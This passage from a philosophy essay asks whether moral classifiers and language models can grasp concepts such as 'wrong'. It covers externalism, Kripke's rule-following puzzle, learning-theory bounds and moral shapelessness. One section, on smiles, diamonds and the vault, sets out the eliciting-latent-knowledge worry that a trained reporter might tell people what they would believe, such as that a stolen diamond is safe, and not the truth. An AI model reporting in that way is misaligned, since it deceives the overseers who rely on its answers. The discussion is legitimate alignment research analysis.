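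The next premise is that what a system represents depends on its function. A state represents rashes if its function is to carry information about rashes, and the parts of a designed system get their functions from the function of the whole. The medical chatbot's function is to diagnose its users, which it would most likely do by tracking their symptoms. The only function of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, is to continue a text in a probable way. Butlin argues that GPT-3 needs information about words to do this, so it can represent the word "rash" but not rashes.

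One objection is that GPT-3 knows a good deal about the world, since it answered 64.3 per cent of the questions correctly on a trivia test without helpful context. Butlin replies that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common in its training text, so a system that tracked common sentences would get such questions right without representing any kings. Such a system would also repeat popular misconceptions. Using GPT-3 later to diagnose illnesses would not support the objection either, because that use played no part in shaping the system.

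Butlin then argues that a good medical chatbot would be able to recombine its representations. It would have to represent swelling in an ankle or an abdomen, and to form the hypothesis that a rash is shingles before choosing questions to test it. So it could have concepts of some kind. Social externalism is the premise that makes them the same as human concepts. Butlin considers three explanations of how a public word can give a person's concept its content, and argues that each would work for a chatbot:

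- The person defers to experts, which means being disposed to change how they use the word so as to match expert use. A chatbot might call a marker-pen drawing on someone's skin a tattoo, and stop doing so when the user corrected it.
- The person takes it for granted that their concept and the public word refer to the same thing. A chatbot could treat its concept *shingles* and the word "shingles" in this way.
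- The person relies on what others say to keep track of things. Someone who knows that curlews are about only because a friend mentions hearing them still has a concept of curlews, and a chatbot could track headaches through its users' reports.

The last premise is that the remaining differences between chatbots and people do not matter. A chatbot may have excellent textbook knowledge of headaches but no experience of pain, whereas people with an incomplete understanding usually have the experience and lack the textbook knowledge. But Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, certainly understood English, and Butlin sees no good reason to deny that she understood colour words.

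Butlin's premise about function is the one I would expect most readers to doubt.

The Othello network that Chalmers describes learned only from sequences of moves, yet it kept track of the board, presumably because that helped it predict the moves. Keeping track of rashes might likewise help a language model predict what people write about them. Even if Butlin is right about GPT-3, the same conclusion may not hold after fine-tuning. On this view, a system's functions include whatever its makers wanted when they modified it. The labels therefore gave a language model a function that concerns acts and not just text if its makers fine-tuned it to pick out wrongful acts, but not if they wanted only to predict what annotators would write. The word-counting classifier could have the same function as the fine-tuned model, but it fails Butlin's test because it cannot recombine anything.

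### Explaining content from outside the system

Cappelen and Dever rely less on what a system can do. They contrast neural networks with a short program that tests whether 5009 is prime. The program's output means that 5009 is prime because the program tries the smaller numbers as divisors and finds that none works, which is what makes a number prime. Nobody can explain what the output of SmartCredit, their credit-scoring network, means by reading its weights in this way, and Cappelen and Dever think it is a mistake to try. Examining a gold doubloon's atoms would not explain why it is valuable, because its value depends on how people treat it. They think the same is true of content, and point out that people interpret one another without knowing how each other's brains are wired.

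Cappelen and Dever start from Saul Kripke's theory of names. Someone gives a thing a name, other people pick the name up, and each of them intends to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark doesn't have this intention, so their use of the name doesn't refer to the emperor. SmartCredit has no such intentions, so Cappelen and Dever look for something more abstract that could play the same role. They propose that its output is about high risk because people labelled the training cases "high risk" or "low risk" and the training procedure rewarded the network for matching those labels. They call this AI Anchoring. By the same reasoning, the output of a moral classifier could be about wrongness even if it were only the number 1.

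Mistaken labels complicate the proposal. Suppose a programmer named Pat marks three borrowers, A, B and C, as high risk by mistake. Cappelen and Dever set out two options. The output could be about whatever the marked cases have in common, which may be the property of being either high risk or one of A, B and C. Or it could be about the property Pat intended to mark, which is high risk. The second option suits moral classifiers better, because it allows a classifier to be mistaken even when it agrees with every labeller.

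The choice of error measure may also affect what the output is about. Suppose a borrower is high risk, and the network lowers its estimated probability of this from 0.01 to 0.001. The penalty rises by less than 2 per cent under the Brier score and by 50 per cent under log loss. Networks trained with the two measures will tend to make different mistakes, and so may track slightly different properties. Cappelen and Dever suggest choosing the theory of content that gives the system's users the most knowledge. This is reasonable if the aim is to interpret an output, but it makes the meaning of "1" depend on what people do with it, much as the meaning of state Q in Dennett's drinks machine depends on who owns the machine. An output can be about wrongness in this sense even if the classifier cannot think about anything.

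They also consider treating the output as evidence, without giving it any content. On this view, a light that comes on for stop signs is evidence of a stop sign but doesn't mean anything. They object that training alone gives little reason to trust the light, since the network may be responding to some obscure property of the training photographs. This is a good reason for caution about any classifier, but it also applies to their own proposal, because anchoring may settle what an output is supposed to track without settling whether it does.

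### Grasping morality "in concept"

In *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) argue that language models grasp morality before anyone fine-tunes them. In their theory, meaning is a relation in which one experience, the sign, picks out another, the object, and a concept consists of many such relations. The concept of fairness is made up of everything that fairness signifies and everything that signifies fairness. A child builds up this concept by hearing what others call fair, and then contributes to it by complaining that something is unfair. Pock and colleagues think language models do something similar when they form connections between words during training and pass them on in the text they generate. Since people work out their values largely in language, they argue, a model trained on enough of it is a small-scale version of society's whole system of meanings.

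Such a model grasps the field of moral discourse rather than a particular morality. Pock and colleagues distinguish this field from the content of morality, which is a system of values for judging acts. When asked whether gay marriage is acceptable, a model can answer as a religious fundamentalist, a libertarian or a hedonist would. Pock and colleagues compare fine-tuning on moral examples to the Ludovico method in *A Clockwork Orange*, in which doctors give the violent Alex drugs that cause nausea while he watches films of immoral acts. Afterwards he feels sick when he sees such acts, but it is doubtful that he has learned anything about morality.

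Some evidence supports part of this. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that directions corresponding to different kinds of moral concern emerge during pretraining and that later training modifies them. The claim that models reflect the whole of society has less support. Pock and colleagues themselves accept that training data may be unrepresentative and that cultures with strong oral traditions may be lost in it. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that models reproduce the dominant Western norms in their training text and do not encode moral pluralism.

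A model that represented every moral outlook might still lack the concept *wrong* in the ordinary sense. It would be like a historian who can explain what Victorians and Spartans condemned. The historian presumably thinks some things are wrong too, but explaining other people's moral views doesn't require that. Pock and colleagues' theory also makes it hard for a model to be mistaken. If a model marks "helping a friend spread fake news" as unproblematic, they suggest reading this as a sign of a real system of moral meaning in society, rather than immediately as an error. That may be a good way to study society, but Burge's patient has the concept *arthritis* only because there is a standard by which he is wrong to think he has it in his thigh.

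### Whether a classifier can defer

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, accept externalism but deny that language models can borrow meaning. Their main target is an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen, which uses the example of Lucy, who has never heard of Peano and reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano (Gödel proved it), so she refers to him. Mandelkern and Linzen think that getting the name from a community that uses it for Peano is enough for her to refer to him, and that language models get their words in the same way.

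Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing also requires an intention to defer, as Kripke's aardvark example shows. The intention can be implicit. Lucy has it because her use of the name comes from a concept she acquired by reading the website, and she would need a second concept to name her own aardvark "Peano". They argue that language models cannot have even an implicit intention to defer. A model receives numbered fragments of text and learns to predict the next one, and a similar network could process amino acid sequences without detecting any difference. A language model also encodes "bat" the same way whether the word refers to an animal or a piece of sports equipment.

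The point about "bat" holds only at the input. Later layers combine each word with the words around it, so the activity for "bat" differs between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, which responded to pictures and to several languages, also suggests that models have states that do more than track fragments of text. It is unclear whether any such state amounts to an implicit intention, but it seems possible to investigate. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue against the idea that a model's outputs inherit meaning somewhat as photocopies do. They argue that the model would have learned exactly the same weights if English sentences had kept their form but meant something completely different. An externalist can accept this, because Burge's patient also has the same brain in both communities.

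A classifier that outputs 0 or 1 has a much weaker claim to borrowed meaning, because it uses no public word. A programmer chooses to display "wrong" for 1, and could display "elm" instead without changing any weights. The classifier does defer to the labels during training, in the sense that it adjusts to them, but it would adjust to reversed labels in the same way, and it stops adjusting when training ends. Burge's patient gives up one belief about arthritis and keeps the rest, whereas the classifier has no other beliefs about wrongness to keep.

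A fine-tuned language model at least produces the word "wrong", and it learned the word from text by people who used it with its usual meaning. If the model can still hold a conversation, a tester could check whether it accepts corrections about a word while keeping its other claims, as the patient does. The tester should also try false corrections, because a model that accepts any speaker's correction is not deferring to the community.

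This ability to borrow doesn't come from the labels, and fine-tuning could even undo the borrowing. Suppose a company trains a model to print "wrong" for any post that breaks its rules, including a rule against mentioning competitors. The model may then be using an old word in a new sense, as with the aardvark's name. Or it may still mean *wrong* and now have some silly moral opinions. We can settle this for the person who calls stools chairs by asking what they intend. For the model, the answer may depend on whether the old connections between "wrong" and other words still affect its output when it prints the label.

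Annotators do have the right intentions, since someone who marks a story "wrong" normally means what other English speakers mean by the word. The label is therefore the last link in a chain of communication like the one Kripke describes, and AI Anchoring adds the classifier as one more link. The meaning passed along depends on the annotators' instructions. Annotators asked whether an act is wrong intend to mark wrongness, while those asked whether most people would condemn it intend to mark expected condemnation, even if both groups produce exactly the same labels. Two classifiers with identical weights could therefore have outputs that mean different things. An externalist should not find this absurd, but the difference lies entirely in the annotators, whose labels can pass on what they meant by a word but not their willingness to accept correction about it.

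### Whether "wrong" works like "elm"

People who cannot recognise an elm can defer to botanists, but there are no experts on wrongness whose authority most speakers accept, so "wrong" may be closer to "chair" in this respect. Deferring to the majority would be a poor substitute. Someone who condemned slavery in a society that accepted it was not misusing the word "wrong", and had no reason to change their mind on learning that most people disagreed. Burge's patient did have a reason to change his mind, because any dictionary could have corrected him, whereas no dictionary can settle a moral question such as whether it is wrong to eat meat.

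A defender of borrowing can reply that speakers borrow the meaning of "wrong", not other people's verdicts about what is wrong. Abolitionists and slave owners could disagree about whether slavery was wrong only because they meant the same thing by the word. This seems right, and a language model might borrow the meaning too. But then something other than the list of acts people call wrong must fix that meaning. One candidate is the word's role in guiding action, which the Moral Twin Earth thought experiment supports. If the word must play that role for anyone who borrows its meaning, a model for which it doesn't would be worse off than Putnam, who at least knows that elms are trees.

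Borrowing should work better for "collusion" than for "conspiracy theory". Competition law defines collusion, courts have recognised authority to apply the definition, and someone who thinks two petrol stations collude whenever one copies the other's prices will usually accept a lawyer's correction. People who believe conspiracy theories, however, often reject both the label and the experts who apply it.

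Cappelen and Dever suggest that artificial systems could be among the experts who determine what words mean. *Technohybridism* (2026) raises the related question of whether a community's use of words changes once it includes the outputs of language models. For "elm", this might be harmless or even useful, because a good classifier could tell elms from beeches better than most people. With "wrong", people might come to agree with a classifier because they had adopted its use of the word, and their agreement would then be poor evidence that it had learned the concept from them.

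## What finite examples fix

Annotators who mark a story "wrong" may mean what other English speakers mean by the word. But the training procedure receives only the stories and the marks, and any finite set of these fits many rules besides the one the annotators had in mind.

### Broken promises and upset people

Suppose some labelled stories vary in two respects: whether someone breaks a promise, and whether someone is upset. In every story marked "wrong", both happen. In every story marked "not wrong", neither does. A rule for labelling such stories needs an answer for each of the four combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The examples supply the answer for two combinations, which leaves four rules that fit:

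| Mark the story "wrong" if | Promise broken, nobody upset | No promise broken, someone upset |
|---|---|---|
| someone breaks a promise | wrong | not wrong |
| someone is upset | not wrong | wrong |
| both happen | not wrong | not wrong |
| either happens | wrong | wrong |

A million more stories of the same kind would not eliminate any of these rules, but one story of a different kind could eliminate two. Suppose Ann promises her dying uncle that she will look after his roses, then lets them wither, and nobody knows or minds. If the annotators mark this "wrong", that eliminates the rules that require someone to be upset. In another story, Ann keeps her promise to lend Bob her car, and her brother sulks because he wanted it. If the annotators mark that "not wrong", only the rule about promises is left.

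Being upset is a proxy feature in the original stories, meaning that it goes with the label but is not what the label means. Breaking a promise is a proxy too. Theft is wrong even when nobody has promised anything, and missing a lunch date to drive someone to hospital is not wrong. The stories include no such cases, and developers who had not thought of them would not know to add them. Real stories also vary in thousands of ways instead of two, so some unwanted rule always fits, such as a rule that breaking promises is wrong only until some date after the last story.

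### Grue and quus

The philosopher Nelson Goodman built a famous puzzle on a rule of that last kind in 1946. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give a version with an up-to-date deadline:

grue = green until 1 January 2030, and blue thereafter

bleen = blue until 1 January 2030, and green thereafter

Every observation of emeralds so far fits the hypothesis that they are grue as well as it fits the hypothesis that they are green. The two hypotheses differ in what they predict jewellers will see in 2030. Most people would say that grue is needlessly complicated, since its definition includes a date for no reason. Goodman answered that people who had grown up with the words "grue" and "bleen" would say the same about green, which they could define only as "grue until 1 January 2030, and bleen thereafter". Which hypothesis is simpler depends on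 the vocabulary one starts with.

Saul Kripke's puzzle, from *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), looks similar. In the account given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant another function, quus:

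x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

All the person's past answers fit both functions. If they meant quus and want to keep using the word as before, they should now answer 5. Kripke agrees that the suggestion is crazy, but he asks what fact about the person makes it false.

Goodman takes it for granted that "green" means green and asks what to predict. Kripke asks what makes it true that a word meant one thing instead of another. As Hacking (1993) reports in *On Kripke's and Goodman's Uses of "Grue"*, Kripke himself described Goodman's question as why we should not predict that grass will be grue in the future, as it has been in the past. He described his own as how anyone knows that they did not mean grue by "green" all along, in which case they should one day start applying the word to the sky.

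Applied to a classifier, Goodman's question is which of the rules that fit the examples training will produce. Developers can find out for any particular case by running the trained program on it. This does not answer Kripke's question. If a network outputs 5 for 68 + 57, it could be an adding machine that has made a mistake or a quus machine working correctly, and running it again will not show which it is.

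One proposal is that people mean addition because they are disposed to give the sum. Kripke replies that the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for numbers too large for anyone to be disposed to add. He also objects that a disposition determines what someone will answer, not what they ought to answer. Peacocke's rule about reference raised the same problem for the word-counting classifier, because if "wrong" means whatever the classifier applies it to, the classifier is never mistaken. Kripke also doesn't think it helps that addition is simpler. Simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about what someone meant, but the sceptic denies that there is any fact about what they meant.

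Kripke calls the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable", and nearly everyone else rejects it too. Cappelen and Dever's AI Anchoring offers a partial answer for machines, because the annotators' intentions supply a standard by which 5 is a mistake. This assumes that the annotators mean plus and not quus, but any doubt about that applies to everybody, so classifiers are no worse off than people. Goodman's question is harder for classifiers, because people mostly agree about how to go on from a few examples, and a program may go on differently.

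### What learning theory guarantees

One reply to Goodman is to draw up a list of candidate rules in advance and assume that the true one is on it. Schapire and Xi (2008), in *COS 511*, a set of lecture notes, state the resulting theorem. Let H be a finite set of candidate rules that contains the true one. Suppose a learner sees m random examples and picks any rule in H that fits them all. The probability that this rule mislabels more than a fraction ε of new cases is at most δ, provided that

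m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

where |H| is the number of rules in H.

The proof starts with a rule that mislabels more than a fraction ε of cases. Its chance of getting a random example right is less than 1 − ε, so its chance of getting all m right is less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that at least one of them fits all the examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives the bound. Slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison credit it to Blumer and colleagues (1987).

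For example, suppose annotators describe each story by twenty yes-or-no features. Each candidate rule selects some of these features and marks a story "wrong" if it has any of them, so there are 2²⁰ rules, a little over a million. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bound is (13.86 + 4.61)/0.05, or about 370 stories. With 99 per cent confidence, any rule on the list that fits them all will mislabel at most 5 per cent of new stories. Doubling the number of rules adds only about 14 stories, but halving the permitted error rate doubles the number of stories needed.

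A million rival rules are therefore no great obstacle, but the list H leaves out most possible rules. There are 2 to the power of 2²⁰ ways to divide all the possible stories into wrong and not wrong. If H contained every one of them, the formula would require about 14.5 million examples, though there are only about a million different stories to label. The small number of examples depends mostly on the list being short, and the theorem does not say where the list should come from. Notes from the University of Washington give a version for rules that some chosen language can describe in fewer than b bits. It holds for any language fixed in advance, so Goodman's imaginary people could apply it to theirs and be just as confident about grue.

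The guarantee also covers only new cases drawn in the same way as the training cases. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. With the 16 rules about promises and upset people, the same ε and δ require 148 stories. If these come from a source in which broken promises and upset people always go together, the theorem correctly guarantees that the learner's rule will do well on further stories from that source. All four remaining rules are perfect there, but the guarantee does not cover Ann's roses.

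Real sources usually contain a few cases that separate a proxy from what it stands for, but not necessarily enough. If one story in a hundred has a broken promise without an upset person, or the reverse, there is about a 23 per cent chance that the 148 stories include no such case. A learner that labels stories by whether someone is upset would mislabel at most 1 per cent of all stories from that source, well within the permitted 5 per cent, even if it missed every broken promise that nobody noticed. It would also get an excellent score on held-out stories from the same source.

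### How trained networks choose among rules that fit

Since the examples do not determine the rule, something about the learner must. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) makes this point about neural networks with more parameters than data. Infinitely many settings of the weights fit the training set exactly but disagree everywhere else. The network's architecture, the method of adjusting the weights, their starting values and when training stops all help determine which setting training produces, and none of these comes from the data. Machine learning researchers call a learner's built-in tendency toward some solutions over others an inductive bias.

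Networks of this kind can fit even randomly assigned labels, so the set of rules they can learn is far too large for the bound to be useful. They still do well on new cases, and many researchers suspect this is because they favour simple rules. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) summarises the evidence. A network with random weights is far more likely to compute a simple function than a complex one, and the probability of a function seems to fall exponentially with the length of its shortest description.

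Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that this explains as much as it seems to. The classical theorems show that a learner with a small set of candidate rules will probably generalise well, and in that sense they justify a preference for simplicity. No theorem shows the same for a learner that picks a simple rule out of an enormous set. They think researchers have taken the word "simplicity" from the old theory and are relying on the good reputation it earned there. This seems right, and Goodman would have recognised the problem, because a rule that is simple for a network need not be simple for a person.

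Aaronson and colleagues try to prove a result about cases that differ from the training cases. They imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs in which the top-left pixel always happens to be red. The photographs are consistent with the hypothesis that the labels swap when that pixel is yellow. Nobody expects a real network to behave this way, but the classical theorems cannot explain why it wouldn't. They propose that learners should prefer sparse rules, which depend on few features. The swapping rule depends on the pixel as well as the animal, and grue depends on the date as well as the stone, so in both examples the sparse rule is the sensible one.

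If the true rule depends on at most k features, then with enough examples, every rule of that kind that fits them will provably also do well on cases from a different source. The proof requires the two sources to match on all the features that either the true rule or the learned rule uses, but the other features may change. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features.

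This condition fails in exactly the cases where proxies cause trouble. If the true rule concerns broken promises and the learner has settled on upset people, the theorem applies only where the two features go together as they did in training. Sparsity eliminates the rules "both happen" and "either happens", since each uses two features, but it does not distinguish between "a promise was broken" and "someone is upset", which use one each. Sparsity also depends on which features are counted as basic, and a language in which "grue" was basic would give the opposite answer about emeralds. Aaronson and colleagues extend the theorem to rules that depend on a few combinations of features, which makes the result depend less on how the inputs are described, but they still assume that experience comes divided into distinguished features.

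A learner's preference can also change as examples accumulate. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a network as if it were looking for the shortest message that would let someone else reproduce all the labels. The message has to describe the rule and then correct its mistakes, so the network prefers the rule with the lowest value of

L + N × D

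Here L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per example needed because of the rule's mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the proxy "someone is upset" takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.05 extra bits per story, while "someone breaks a promise" takes 500 bits and needs no extra bits. The proxy gives the shorter total description until there are 8,000 stories, after which the rule about promises does. But if every training story has both features or neither, the proxy needs no extra bits either, and its total is shorter however many stories there are.

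Marty and colleagues tested the theory on networks that classified pictures of handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. The colour of each digit was an easy but unreliable clue. As the amount of data changed, the networks relied on the features the theory had predicted. The theory also predicts that more data can make the problem worse. Each picture carried a small watermark that depended on which of several sources it came from, and with enough data it becomes worthwhile to memorise the watermarks and use them to guess the label. A moral classifier trained on stories from two websites, one with stricter annotators, could do something similar. Given enough stories, it would become worthwhile to learn each website's usual writing style, and the classifier would then judge an act partly by the style of the person describing it.

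Variety may help even when no example separates the proxy from the intended rule. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes models trained on a task with an abstract rule. In the most extreme version, particular tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) always had particular roles, so a model could succeed either by learning the rule or by memorising each token's role. When the researchers reversed the assignments, models trained on a vocabulary of only 100 tokens failed, while models with larger vocabularies kept following the rule. Based on the theory of Marty and colleagues, the reason may be that a list of tokens and their roles gets longer as the vocabulary grows, whereas the rule does not.

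This is encouraging, but varied examples favour whichever rule is easier to learn, whether or not it is the one the annotators meant. Stories in which people show they are upset in many different ways would make that proxy harder to learn, but people also break promises in many different ways, which makes the intended rule hard to learn too.

How easily a system learns a concept depends on what it has learned before. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes that when training starts from a pretrained model, the model's built-in preferences may include the earlier training data, as represented in its weights. If a language model already represents promises, distress and perhaps wrongness, a few hundred labels could be enough to pick out one of them.

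### Smiles, diamonds and the vault

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to get AI systems to pursue what their makers intend, have long worried that labelled examples don't settle what a label covers. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned as the basic values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, objects that a powerful system built this way might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard had replied that a superintelligent machine would hardly confuse such things with people. Yudkowsky answers that a system can tell two things apart without knowing which of them the label covers. If the training set contains only smiles, frowns, cats and boats, it is equally consistent with a rule that counts microscopic smiley faces as smiles and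 a rule that excludes them.

He illustrates this with a story about the US Army that he has never managed to trace and that may not be true. Researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest, and it then correctly classified another 100 photographs that they had held out. The Pentagon found that it did no better than chance on new pictures. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. The story is useful even if it never happened, because testing on held-out photographs did not reveal the problem.

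Yudkowsky has a second worry, which more varied photographs would not remove. Someone could show a machine any number of people from ancient Greece, each labelled as alive or dead, and this would not help it decide whether switching off the life support of a patient with severe brain damage is murder. No such patients existed then, so the considerations that matter in their case did not affect the labels. The army's researchers knew which photographs contained tanks, but someone labelling ancient Greeks need not have had any view about life support, and people who meet the question for the first time may have to work out what they think. Yudkowsky calls categories like these "unnatural", because their boundaries depend on what people value.

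Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a wiki about alignment, tries to avoid values by using an example that seems perfectly clear. A machine must make as much diamond as possible, where diamond is carbon whose atoms are each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the machine's model of the world has atoms as its basic objects and represents carbon by the number 6. Its makers can then define diamond as objects of type 6, each bonded to exactly four others of type 6. Later, the machine discovers nuclear physics, and atoms are no longer basic objects in its best model. A person would say that carbon atoms have turned out to be nuclei with six protons, together with their electrons. That connection is not part of the definition, and the article reports that nobody has a formula for translating the definition into the new model.

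The example uses a definition written by hand, but labelled examples would have the same weakness. Someone sorting diamonds from other stones is not thinking about neutrons, so the labels do not settle whether a crystal of carbon-14 counts as a diamond. This hardly matters for diamonds, but Arbital compares it with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once we describe people in terms of brain regions and mental abilities, we have to decide which of these make someone a person, and the answer determines how much we should care about chimpanzees. A classifier of wrong acts needs some answer to this question, because whether an act is wrong often depends on whom it harms.

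Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, present a harder version, in which the unwanted rule describes the annotators themselves. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a false picture, and the predictor must in some sense represent this to predict the picture. The system's makers therefore train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

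Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents about the diamond into an answer. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. They agree whenever people are right. When a thief has fooled the camera, the direct translator's answer is that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator's is that it is safe. Christiano and colleagues do not claim to know which reporter training would produce, but they point out that if the annotators ever make a mistake, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces the mistake.

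If we replace the diamond with wrongness, the choice is between a model that marks what is wrong and a model that marks what annotators would call wrong. A story like the one about Ann's roses cannot separate them, because they differ only on stories the annotators misjudge, and those stories would be mislabelled. Christiano and colleagues chose the diamond partly because questions about it are not philosophically fraught, so the moral version can only be harder.

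Rewarding the reporter for some other sign of honesty may still produce a human simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses one such proposal, which rewards reporters whose answers are sensitive to what is going on inside the predictor. A human simulator could satisfy this by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. It would pick one of the situations that a person might think possible after seeing the video, and answer as if that one were real. This would be a strange thing for training to produce, but the researchers want a method that works in the worst case, so even a strange counterexample counts against a proposal.

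Using better-informed annotators is a less ambitious remedy, and it would help more with conspiracies than with morality. If investigators find messages between the owners of two petrol stations, they can go back and label the earlier price rises as collusion, although nobody watching at the time could have known. Training on such labels gives a classifier some incentive to do more than predict what observers would have believed, though it will learn only from conspiracies that someone eventually discovered. Hindsight can also correct factual mistakes in moral cases, such as when it emerges that Ann let the roses die, but it can't reliably correct a mistaken moral view that all the annotators share. If they had all accepted slavery, their labels would have fitted a model of their opinions better than a model of the moral truth.

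### Why the argument does not rule out learning "cat"

Much of this seems to apply equally to learning the concept "cat". Yudkowsky calculates that a black-and-white image 256 pixels square has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2 to the power of 65,536 possible images, and 2 to the power of that number ways of sorting them into two groups. Any realistic set of labelled photographs leaves a vast number of those ways open. Yet classifiers learn to recognise cats, and so do small children who have seen only a few. If the number of rival rules were enough to prevent a system from learning "wrong", it would also prevent anyone from learning "cat".

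This reply defeats the simple argument from counting. Yudkowsky draws a more modest conclusion from his figures, that supervised learning is "almost entirely a matter of inductive bias". There are several reasons to doubt that the inductive biases that work for cats also work for normative and conspiratorial concepts.

Cats have fur, whiskers, a characteristic shape and cat parents, and these features nearly always occur together. A learner that relies on the wrong ones will still agree with everyone else about almost every animal. Rules based on different features give different results for stuffed cats and robot cats, which are rare and don't matter much. Rival rules about wrongness give different results for promises that it would be harmful to keep, lies that spare someone's feelings and harms that nobody notices. These cases are common, and they are the ones people most want answered.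 Annotators also seldom mislabel cats, so a rule that describes cats and a rule that describes what annotators call cats are nearly the same.

With collusion, the difficulty may lie in the input rather than the rule. A classifier that sees only the prices at two petrol stations cannot tell a secret agreement from a rise in the wholesale price, even with the right preferences. It might be able to if it also had evidence about what the owners said to each other.

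Image classifiers that succeed with cats may also not have learned the human rule. Classifiers that can mistake a slightly altered panda for a gibbon have probably found a rule that agrees with the human one only over a limited range of images. On the discrimination account of concepts, this may be close enough, though it would not satisfy Fodor. A moral classifier with the same limitation might disagree with people on the cases that matter.

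People also have only finite experience. Children hear a limited number of acts called wrong, along with some explanations and scolding, and they learn to judge acts that no one has described to them. So if people have the concept of wrongness, finite experience must be enough for a learner with a suitable bias towards some rules over others. A network's bias towards simple rules is suitable only if the right rule is fairly simple in terms of the features the network can represent. That is plausible for the concept of a cat, but some philosophers deny that wrong acts share any pattern that can be stated without words like "wrong".

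## Shapelessness and the learning of moral terms

It can be cruel to kick a dog, make fun of someone who is easily hurt, or overlook someone when sending out party invitations, but it usually isn't cruel to cause pain during a spinal tap. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* takes these examples from the philosopher Margaret Little, who thinks that nobody can say what the cruel acts have in common, or why the spinal tap is different, without using the concept of cruelty. The shapelessness thesis extends this claim to evaluative words in general, holding that the things such a word applies to share no non-evaluative pattern. If the thesis is true, a program that learns from labelled stories may have no pattern to find.

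It is easy to confuse three claims here:

- **There is no pattern.** Cruel acts have nothing in common apart from being cruel, unless appearing on a list of cruel acts counts.
- **There is no short statement of the pattern.** Cruel acts have something descriptive in common, but it is too complicated for anyone to write down.
- **The pattern is invisible without evaluative interests.** Only someone who cares about things like humiliation and suffering, or can imagine caring about them, can see why cruel acts belong together.

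Of the three claims, only the claim that there is no pattern implies that no learner could learn from labels. Most arguments for shapelessness support one of the other two.

### McDowell's outsider

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in 1985. Thick concepts, such as *cruel*, *tactful* and *lewd*, seem to both evaluate and describe. *Good* and *wrong* are thin, because someone told only that an act was wrong learns very little about what kind of act it was.

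R. M. Hare thought that the two sides of a thick concept come apart. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, writes out a view of this kind for *tactful*:

x is tactful if and only if x is T, and x is good in virtue of being T

Hare held that anyone who calls one act good because it fits some non-evaluative description T must say the same of every other act that fits T. T alone would then pick out all the tactful acts, and a classifier that had learned T could label them perfectly without evaluating anything.

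John McDowell argued against this picture in 1981. He imagined a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider who does not share the outlook behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is the word "lewd", and an outsider who cannot even imagine caring about the sexual morality that people express with it. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If *lewd* consisted of an evaluation plus a description that fits all and only lewd things, someone could learn to apply the word correctly, even to new cases, without understanding its evaluative point.
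2. Nobody could do that.
3. Therefore *lewd* does not divide up in this way.

A text classifier trained from scratch is a complete outsider, so the second premise implies that it will fail to master the word. But for McDowell, mastery means getting novel cases right and recognising one's own mistakes, and a good score on held-out jokes from the same website would show neither.

Evaluative differences depend on differences of other kinds, a relation philosophers call supervenience. If one joke is lewd and another is not, they must differ in their wording, their audience or some other ordinary respect. McDowell accepts this but denies that it guarantees a descriptive pattern. Suppose someone tossed a coin for every possible joke, using a single toss for jokes that were alike in every respect, and wrote down "lewd" for heads and "not lewd" for tails. The resulting list would satisfy supervenience,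 but a program could learn it only by storing it.

If the outsider would fail, there could be several reasons. Roberts describes a proposal by Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka on which the meaning of "tactful" specifies only the general sort of feature that makes an act tactful, perhaps one related to concern for other people's feelings. Speakers have to use evaluative judgment to work out which features of that sort count. There could still be a complete descriptive pattern, but an outsider would be very unlikely to spot it.

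Simon Blackburn gives the example of the word "fat" said with a sneer. People who use it this way may not apply it to Pavarotti, because they admire him too much. The description and the sneer are separate parts of this usage, but an outsider who had learned only to recognise fat people would still misapply the word.

The outsider's failure would therefore not prove that there is no pattern. McDowell thinks there may be none, but as Roberts points out, he offers no argument that this is so. He only tries to remove a prejudice against the possibility.

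### The argument from learning

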